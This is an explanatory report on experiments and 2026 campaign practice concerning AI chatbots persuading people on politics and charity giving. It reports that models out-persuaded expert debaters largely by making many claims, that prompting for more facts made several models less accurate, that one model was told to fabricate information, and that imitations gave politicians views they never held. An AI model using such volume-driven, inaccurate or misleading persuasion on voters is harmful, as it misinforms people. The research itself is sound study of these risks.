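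| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures give the percentage points of people who switched to the chatbot's side. The researchers rank Claude first and Grok last, with GPT and Gemini in between, and the overall figures support that order. But with the basic prompt alone, GPT-5 is more persuasive than Claude, so the ranking partly reflects how each model responds to the information prompt. GPT-5's drop from 20.4 to 11.0 is probably not due to chance, because the information prompt also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in August.

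To look for an explanation, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often with the basic prompt. Opinions did not change more in conversations with more named sources and numbers. These correlations don't establish that urging action changed opinions, since a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced.

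### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, describes contests between models and skilled people who had time to prepare, money at stake and a live conversation with each persuadee. The other comparisons used a campaign video, which couldn't reply; ordinary volunteers, who debated GPT-4; and consultants, who wrote only single messages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported the study, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

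Three of its four experiments measured how far a typed conversation of about 14 minutes moved opinion on a British policy proposal, on a 0–100 scale, compared with a non-political chat. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all used the information prompt. If that prompt holds back OpenAI's newer models, as it did GPT-5, they may have performed below their best.

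The researchers sought strong human opponents for the models. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 people recruited through Prolific and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the ten policy proposals, choosing those they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

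| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | The proposals a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

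Skill mattered, since champion debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary people, a difference of 3.6 points. But the models outperformed the debaters by an even larger margin.

Despite their career experience, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. The canvassers usually ask for donations, which may not take the same skills as arguing policy in a chat window. The tournament winners had already shown they were good at this exact task.

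Averages can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. Because most people had held only about 10 to 25 conversations, the method moves each person's estimate towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the models, compared with about 16 expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the models. The results give no sign that anyone was more persuasive than the models, though the study could have missed a rare exception.

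The models' lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This gives some support to the idea that knowledge protects people, though the protection was modest. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

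The human persuaders may have used the wrong approach. They said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the models' conversations.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so the researchers tried the same with persuasion. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the model, read the instructions the model had used, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the model would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

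The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The models' lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 comes from comparing the debaters with the models in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table above is based on the models' average across three experiments.) A course longer than eight hours might have helped more, but the debaters had already seen exactly how their opponent worked.

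In the same experiment, the researchers made some of the models write like the debaters by delaying each reply for about a minute and a half and instructing the models to keep it short. The models didn't follow the length instruction exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the average length close to the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted models (points) |
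|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Less than 1 | About 37 | 0 |

The debaters' claim counts are derived from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent. When the models were held to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6). This is the best evidence on why the models won, because a computer randomly assigned persuadees to the restricted version. It also rules out longer conversations as the explanation, since restricted and unrestricted conversations had about the same number of turns.

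The restriction appears to have mainly reduced the information the models provided. Persuadees' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. The restricted models also seemed more human. An instant reply of nearly 300 words is a strong clue that the partner is a machine, so some people may have responded differently because they suspected this.

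Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about the same gain in persuasion. That helps explain why cutting 25 claims reduced the models' effect by only 4.2 points. At the 0.30 points per claim found in the earlier British study, the reduction would have been 7.5 points.

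The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose them better or explained them more fully. The quantity of facts alone also makes it hard to explain GPT-5's poor results with the information prompt, unless the prompt made the model do less of something else that mattered, such as urging people to act. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

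The chat interface may have exaggerated the models' advantage by slowing people down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could pass off AI text as their own, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could respond faster than these debaters did. But writing quickly is a real ability of the models, and no campaign would slow down its own chatbot to match human speed.

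### Raising money

For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose a task that suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each persuadee talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude increased both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, which matches these averages. The exact ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

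People said Claude was more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. This is some evidence that a model can win by means other than overwhelming people with facts, although people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything. People can also give away a £1 bonus they have just received more easily than their own savings, and donating it is very different from making the regular payments that charities depend on.

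### What was left months later

In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The models' remaining effect was small but statistically distinguishable from zero, while the humans' was not. The models' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In earlier studies, about a third of the effect remained after a month, and much of that evidently fades later. By these estimates, the models kept 14 per cent of their effect and the humans 5 per cent, but the human figure is so uncertain that it could be as high as a quarter. The models' effect was larger to begin with, so it could have stayed larger even if their arguments lasted no better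 in proportion.

The follow-up found no sign that the models' effects faded faster than the humans', although psychologists would expect opinions formed without much scrutiny to fade sooner, and the models' long, instant replies left little time for scrutiny. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that people weren't only being polite when they changed their answers, since politeness wouldn't last for months. The other 11 points could have been real changes that people later forgot or reversed, or partly politeness all along.

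The effect on giving didn't last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

### Whether any of this applies to politicians

None of these contests included a politician as a persuader, though the closest study used politicians' words. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers that guests had given on Question Time, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the same questions and the opening paragraph of each guest's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. In June 2024, 948 Britons rated the real and imitated answers without knowing that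 AI had written any of them.

Half of the panellists in the programmes were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people, doctors and writers. Raters found the imitations more authentic, more coherent and more relevant to the question. On a scale from 0 (neither version has an advantage) to 1 (every comparison favours the same version), the imitations' advantage was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence when people saw one answer at a time. When they saw both answers side by side, the advantage in authenticity fell to 0.28.

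People rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to the wrong guest, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they read. But the imitations could mislead them about what a guest believed. About half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer, and in a sample of 50 of those, 13 took a different position altogether. This suggests that about one imitation in eight gave the guest an opinion the guest hadn't expressed.

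Herbold told 404 Media that the comparison was "a bit unfair" (*Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*). The guests were speaking unprepared on live television, and transcripts of such speech read badly beside edited prose. Relevance is also a harsh test for politicians, who may avoid a question because the answer would lose votes. In the same sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo answered the question in 14 where the guest didn't, and the guest answered in two where the model didn't.

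There was at least one exception. The University of Passau's *Passau study receives broad media coverage* reports that people rated the real answers of Andy Burnham, whom the university described as Britain's next prime minister, as more authentic than the imitations. The data included fewer than five answers per guest on average, so this exception could easily be luck and doesn't show that successful politicians are harder to imitate.

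Above all, Herbold and colleagues didn't measure persuasion. They didn't ask people for their views on the issues before and after reading, so an answer could score well on all three ratings without changing anyone's mind. The study is good evidence that a model can write believable answers in a politician's name, but not that those answers would win more or fewer votes than the politician's own.

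The text-based contests don't settle that either, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that politicians "may fare better" than the people it tested. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts the best human persuaders in a class above typical professionals and gives the example of Bill Clinton discussing politics in person. World debating champions may belong in that class too, but they win by persuading trained judges, while a politician has to persuade people who didn't come to hear an argument.

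If the models won by writing quickly, a spoken contest should take away part of their advantage. The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150. A model would need about two minutes to read one of its 294-word replies aloud, and a listener could interrupt. However, the researchers cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and in which skilled listening over video didn't make people more persuasive. A politician's voice and manner may therefore add less than politicians suppose, though those studies didn't cover meeting voters on the doorstep or speaking to a full hall.

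A politician also has a record and a party. The debaters and canvassers in the text conversations were anonymous strangers, which removed any advantage they might have had from reputation or trust. Outside an experiment, a voter may back a policy because a leader she trusts supports it, without hearing any argument. That leader's support could put off voters on the other side, so a politician might do better than a model among supporters and worse among opponents.

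GPT-4 gained no significant advantage overall from imitating Democrats and Republicans, which was the closest any of these contests came to testing party loyalty. But its messages never named a party, and readers identified the right one only 46 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show how voters respond when they know which side the persuader is on.

A fair test of models against politicians would be difficult to design. Hiding the politician's name would remove much of what makes a politician persuasive, but revealing it would mean comparing a model's arguments with the politician's arguments and fame combined. Researchers could separate the effects of argument and fame by assigning some voters to a named politician, some to the same politician speaking anonymously, and some to a model. A fourth group could talk to a model that the politician had openly authorised to speak for the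 campaign, which is the version a campaign would be most likely to use.

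## Whether the persuasive claims were true, and whether listeners could tell

The models beat their human opponents largely by making more claims in the same conversation. Whether that leaves voters better informed depends on how many of the claims are true. The large British study alone produced 466,769 claims, too many to check by hand.

### How a model checked the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o to fact-check the persuading models' messages. One listed every fact-checkable claim. The other searched the web for each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

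Two professional fact-checkers also rated the accuracy of 198 of the messages, and the correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.84. That is high for this kind of work. When three professionals rated the same 207 news articles for an earlier project, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with one another.

But a correlation shows only that two raters put claims in a similar order. A checker that scored every claim 10 points too high would still correlate perfectly with an accurate one. The researchers chose messages that covered a range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the professionals never tested the checker on messages from the newer models, which made more errors. A checker from the same family as some of the persuaders may also share their mistakes, though searching the web should catch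 many of them.

The cut-off at 50 is also crude, because it forces half-true claims into one category or the other. This matters less, because using the full scale gave much the same results. The method is good enough to detect large differences between conditions, but small differences and exact percentages are less reliable.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and the average score was 77. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate, but the newest commercial models broke this pattern. In the second of the three experiments, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a small Llama model. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

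The information prompt, which made these models more persuasive, also made them less accurate:

| Model | Claims rated accurate, other prompts | Claims rated accurate, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4.5's accuracy differed between the two experiments by about as much as it differed between prompts, so it would be unwise to quote any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model. The drop in accuracy between prompts within each experiment is firmer evidence, because the prompts were assigned at random.

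The errors occurred even though the prompt called for high-quality facts. A plausible explanation is that a model soon runs out of well-known facts. To make 25 claims about rural bus services, for example, it would need local figures and obscure examples, which are the kinds of detail that models get wrong most often.

Other changes had mixed effects. Each row of the table compares models with a change to the same kind of model without it, except the last row, which compares an instruction to fabricate with the ordinary information prompt.

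| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

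The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. The third, imitation training, made the open models noticeably more accurate without making them less persuasive, so gains in one don't always reduce the other.

The number of false claims a voter hears grows faster than the percentage of claims that are false. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, prompt and training. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share rated inaccurate gives a rough count of the false claims in each conversation.

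| | Claims | Share inaccurate | Inaccurate claims | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 5.6 | 16% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 22.5 | 30% | 6.8 | 15.8 |

Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore heard nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. Four times as many claims would have meant 3.6 errors at the same error rate, and the higher error rate nearly doubled that. The number of accurate claims also rose, by about 11. Whether the listener ended up better informed depends on which claims they remembered and how much the false ones mattered.

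### Whether the errors did the persuading

False claims might persuade better than true ones, because a model can make an invented statistic as striking as necessary. The errors might instead be a by-product of pushing models to make more claims. The figures so far fit either explanation.

When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one claim in 40. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, so small a change would hardly affect anyone's opinion. The result suggests that a campaign would have gained nothing by telling this model to lie, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive lies are.

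Their other test compared all the conditions in each experiment. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both make 20 claims, but one gets two wrong and the other gets six wrong. If false claims were causing the persuasion, the second version should change opinions more. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind in any of the three experiments after adjusting for the total number of claims. This evidence is correlational, since the versions also differed in other ways, but it covers far more variation in accuracy than the fabrication test.

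The election experiments suggest the same thing. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasive effect. In the American experiment, conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about personality. The Canadian chatbots that had to argue without facts were about 5 points less accurate than the standard ones on a 0–100 scale, and they were also less persuasive.

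So false claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones, but they may still persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 89 per cent for all claims. If the inaccurate claims had not helped persuade people, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. There were only 13 groups, so the gap may be partly luck, but the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

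If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a campaign could remove its chatbot's errors without making it much less persuasive, provided it could find enough true claims to replace them. That should be possible on most policy questions, where both sides have real evidence. It is harder when nearly all the evidence is on one side. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, it lost much of its persuasive effect.

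### Why the pro-Trump chatbot made more errors

Lin and colleagues used a search model from the company Perplexity to rate the accuracy of their chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, the chatbot arguing for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than the one arguing for Harris. With standard instructions, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates also scored lower in Canada and Poland, but only by about 2 points and 6 points. On the psychedelics ballot measure, the chatbots for the two sides were about equally accurate.

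Vargiu and Nai describe claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries and models. This is fair for the American result but overstates the Canadian one.

Most of the American gap came early in the conversation. The published estimates imply that the pro-Trump chatbot's score rose from about 53 for its first message to about 83 for its last, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose from about 88 to 92. The gap therefore shrank from about 35 points to about 9, which a single average doesn't show.

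The researchers made three checks on the American result. In the first, they had 12 other models, including DeepSeek-V3, Grok 2 and several versions of Llama, write an opening reply to 400 of the participants. Every model's pro-Trump replies were less accurate, by an average of 49 points, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one company's model. But the gap in the experiment had also been widest in opening messages, and the same Perplexity model rated them all.

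The second check tested a Perplexity model on the 207 news articles that professionals had rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average. It predicted their verdicts very well when all three had agreed and less well when they hadn't. However, a different Perplexity model rated the chatbots, and a news article is easier to check than an argument about a candidate's character.

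Finally, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans said how far they agreed with the checker's ratings of 80 chatbot statements. For every statement, the average response was on the agreeing side of the scale. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker can't explain the gap. The evidence is a little too weak for that conclusion, because participants saw the checker's verdict before giving their own, and people tend to go along with a verdict that comes with reasons. Agreement was also mild, at 4.4 on a six-point scale. Asking people to rate the statements without showing them the verdicts would have been a better test.

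One explanation for the gap is that models learned more falsehoods from one side. Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia). If the training text contained more false claims supporting Trump than supporting Harris, a model arguing for Trump would be more likely to repeat them. The smaller gaps in Canada and Poland would also fit this explanation if the imbalance were smaller there, but none of these experiments measured the training text.

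Another possibility is that some chatbots had a harder case to make. The 12 additional models were especially inaccurate when they defended Trump's personal qualities. Vouching for his integrity a few months after his criminal conviction is harder than defending his tax cuts. If this is right, the gap has more to do with Trump than with the right in general, which would help explain why it was so much smaller in the other two elections.

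The checker's standards may also have contributed. One of the referees asked whether it is a factual claim at all to say that Trump managed the pandemic effectively. The researchers replied that their chatbots' claims about character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". That concedes quite a lot. Some of the examples they published look more like disputes over interpretation than errors:

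| Chatbot's message | Score | The checker's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs led to substantial growth | 25 | Much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years |
| Trump's support for school choice aims to improve all schools | 20 | One-sided, with no mention of criticisms |
| Harris is known for her transparency | 0 | Subjective and heavily biased |
| Harris supports Medicare for All | 25 | She had dropped the policy |
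| A tax on unrealised capital gains would hurt the economy | 95 | Accurate on the details, though biased towards Trump |

Only the Medicare claim is a plain factual error, and even that was once true. The checker penalised one-sidedness in messages for both candidates, but not consistently. One pro-Harris message scored 100 despite including the claim that Arizona had reinstated a 160-year-old abortion ban, which the state had repealed in spring 2024, months before the experiment began.

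These few examples come from thousands of messages, so they can't show which way any bias ran overall, but they give reason to doubt the exact size of the gap. The finding that the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate is well supported, since it held across 13 systems and in the judgement of a mixed group of voters. The broader claim that models are less accurate when they argue for the right rests on much smaller gaps in two other elections.

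### True claims that mislead

The Arizona message is an example of paltering, or misleading people with true statements, a problem that affects all of these figures. The Good Men Project quotes David Rand as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot could tell a voter that burglaries fell by 10 per cent under the current mayor. If they fell by 20 per cent in every neighbouring city, the claim would be true but would give the voter the wrong idea of the mayor's record.

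Hackenburg and colleagues checked each claim separately, so a conversation made up entirely of accurate but misleading claims would score 100 per cent. Their 81 per cent is the share of individual claims that were accurate, and the share of conversations that left people with a fair picture could be much lower.

Lin and colleagues' checker read longer passages, so it could take omissions into account. It gave a score of 75 to a message saying that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, because the promise was real but the message left out his earlier budgets, which had proposed reducing Medicare spending. This approach makes low scores harder to interpret, because a low score may mean that a fact is wrong, that important context is missing, or that the checker marked the message down for its tone.

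Neither method is easy to remedy, because every argument leaves something out. These participants heard only one side's chatbot, whereas a jury hears one-sided closing speeches from lawyers on both sides.

### What listeners noticed

In the 2026 contest study, people reported whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the results of a fact-check of the conversation. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense of being lied to was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in people's suspicions.

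Measurement error may partly explain the weak correlation. Automated checks make mistakes, which weakens any correlation. The debaters also made only about three claims per conversation, so a single error could raise their share of inaccurate claims from zero to a third. But the true correlation would have to be many times larger than the measured one for suspicion to be a useful guide to accuracy.

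People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so a voter's feeling that a chatbot has informed her is poor evidence that it has. People said they learned more from models that made more claims, but some of what they learned was wrong.

The pace of the conversations probably made false claims harder to catch. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, and the listener also had to read the rest of the text and write replies. Few people could check claims at that rate. A suspicious listener could look up one or two, but she couldn't tell from the wording which ones to check.

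Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Replacing a human canvasser with a chatbot could therefore make what voters hear more or less accurate, depending on which model the campaign picks. The researchers point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a chatbot could improve on it without being perfectly accurate.

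But a more accurate persuader can still tell a listener more false things if it makes more claims. Suppose a debater makes three claims and gets one wrong, while a model makes 37 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The listener hears one false claim and two true ones from the debater, and roughly two false claims and 35 true ones from the model. Whether she is better off with the model depends on what the false claims are about. A wrong date may not matter, while a false claim that a candidate plans to abolish pensions could outweigh everything else she has heard.

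### Whether knowledge protected them

The original worry was about people who know little about the subject. A direct test would measure what people know, randomly assign them to hear true or false claims, and see whether the false claims are more persuasive to people who know less. None of these political experiments did this, so the evidence is indirect.

In the contest study, the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0). This difference held up after the researchers corrected for having tested 14 characteristics, and the only other characteristic that clearly affected the lead was people's initial opinion. So knowledge does seem to matter, but it cut the lead by only about a quarter, and models still persuaded better-informed people considerably more than human persuaders did.

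The result also doesn't show that knowledgeable people recognized the false claims as false. The figures measure the gap in persuasiveness between models and humans. If knowledge made people a quarter less responsive to any persuader, the gap would shrink by a quarter even if nobody noticed an error. Someone who already knows the main arguments has less to learn from hearing them again, whether they are true or false.

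Lin and colleagues' results fit this simpler explanation. The effects were consistently smaller among people more involved in politics, though even those people shifted their views. However, involvement isn't the same as knowledge, and the analysis was exploratory. Americans' long familiarity with Trump could likewise have reduced persuasion without making anyone better at spotting errors.

Lin and colleagues found no sign that graduates' views shifted less than other people's, which suggests that general education gives little protection against a persuasive chatbot. Trust in AI better predicted whose views would shift, so a voter's opinion of AI may matter more than her schooling. But distrust is an imperfect defence, because it makes people discount a chatbot's true claims along with its false ones.

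## What campaigns and voters did with chatbots in 2026

The people in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot. Campaigns that used chatbots in 2026 had to get voters to answer an unexpected text message, and nearly all voters ignored it. Far more people asked ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT their own questions about elections.

### How a texting programme works

Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one such system, Convos. A campaign supplies material such as the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, which Convos uses to train an AI agent. The agent sends voters a short "starter text" and answers those who reply, for as long as they want to keep texting. It stops when a voter opts out, and co-founder Andrew Missey says it can recognise an opt-out request from context.

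Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told NPR that the company's agent replies within 30 seconds and in any language. Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Long blocks of text with a link at the end no longer work well, because voters get so many of them.

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. Neither article describes the AI handing a conversation back to staff, so it is unclear what happens when a voter asks something the approved material doesn't cover.

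Carroll says that Convos, unlike ChatGPT, draws only on its client's data. But campaign texting agents in general run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Approved material gives the model accurate information to repeat, which should reduce invention, but the model may still misstate it. Approved material also doesn't prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, since a campaign will approve the facts that flatter its candidate.

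Campaigns use the agents both to persuade voters and to record what voters ask and complain about, which they use to plan later messages. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, described this to Javaid as "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before".

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

In April 2026, Wisconsin elected Chris Taylor, a liberal judge and former Democratic legislator, to a ten-year term on its Supreme Court. Before the vote, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text people it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the fullest account.

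Defend Our Courts had worked on a similar race in Pennsylvania in 2025, where it raised $5 million to support three justices who won. Its co-founder Joe Bachman turned to Convos after seeing that, less than two months before the election, most Wisconsin residents still didn't know whom to support. The company trained the agent on Taylor's voting history and policy positions, and on the practical details of the election that voters asked about.

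In one message, the sender asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited the voter to reply at any time before election day. The group said it wanted to help people make an informed decision, but its messages supported Taylor. Taylor's campaign replied that it couldn't control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently.

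More than 1.1 million people received a text. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that over 10,000 people responded, and Deseret News reports more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. These are almost certainly the same count, because a single reply is enough to start a conversation. The best estimate is therefore a little over 10,000 conversations, or about 0.9 per cent of recipients. That count comes from the group itself, and neither outlet reports how long the conversations lasted or whether the count includes people who replied only to ask for the texts to stop.

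Taylor won easily and gave the court's liberals a 5–2 majority, but her victory isn't evidence that the texts worked. To measure their effect, Defend Our Courts could have withheld the texts from a random part of its list and then surveyed both groups. Neither outlet mentions such a comparison.

Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication technology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the use of chatbots on voters a "slippery slope". He said that spreading misinformation was always possible, but that it used to be very hard to do at scale while responding to events almost in real time. The Wisconsin case supports only part of this claim about scale, because the system could send more than a million messages but couldn't make people answer them.

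### The midterm campaigns

Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that, Carroll told Javaid. The total across all vendors is unknown, partly because clients prefer to keep quiet. Santalucia said this is because candidates don't want to share a technique that works and nobody knows yet how the public will react.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a heavily Republican House seat in West Virginia, did talk about using AI texting. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local support. He said that using AI texting was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening to them. A small campaign may not have enough volunteers to do that without AI.

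Some vendors go further than Convos and train their bots to sound like the politician they represent, Javaid reports. Aaron Sheeks, chief executive of the vendor Akillion, prefers to describe its product as a trained "AI employee" that can discuss police reform, education or taxes.

Vendors' figures on response rates are hard to reconcile. Santalucia said 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to Vector Political's texts, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts, close to the Wisconsin rate. Both statements could be true if each person received five to ten texts on average, or if many responses were too short for the firm to count as conversations.

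The difference affects estimates of how many voters have the kind of conversation that researchers tested. The table shows both response rates applied to 100,000 people, assuming that Santalucia's figure for longer exchanges holds for each.

| Response rate | People who reply | People who exchange ten or more texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 0.9% | About 900 | 90–180 |
| Vector Political, 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 |

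Even at the most favourable rate, 98 per cent of the people on the list never have a long conversation. Those who do are also unusual. Some are presumably already interested in the race, and some may enjoy arguing with a machine. Santalucia said a few people talk to the firm's agent for hours.

Critics of these systems often have their own products to sell. Josh Justice, who runs the older texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that he didn't think it was ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. But the response rates support a criticism from Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital marketing. She said that campaigns have overused text messages and that AI is a poor way to rescue a channel people already hate. A woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she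 received up to five political texts a day and couldn't tell who had sent them.

Telling voters that they are texting with an AI may put off fewer of them than campaigns fear. Missey said that some people are more willing to reply, and have longer conversations, when they learn from the first text that they are talking to an AI. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a company that encourages its clients to disclose their use of AI.

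Rifkin named false answers as one of the risks and added that people can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice. Neither he nor Javaid gave an example of a campaign bot telling a voter something false, and the Wisconsin coverage doesn't contain one either. This is only weak evidence that the bots were accurate, because opponents and journalists can check a false television advertisement, but a false text message may be seen only by the voter who received it, who would find it hard to spot the error.

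*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), written after the midterms, summarizes a meeting of researchers held days before the vote. It says that fundamental questions remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

### Covert use

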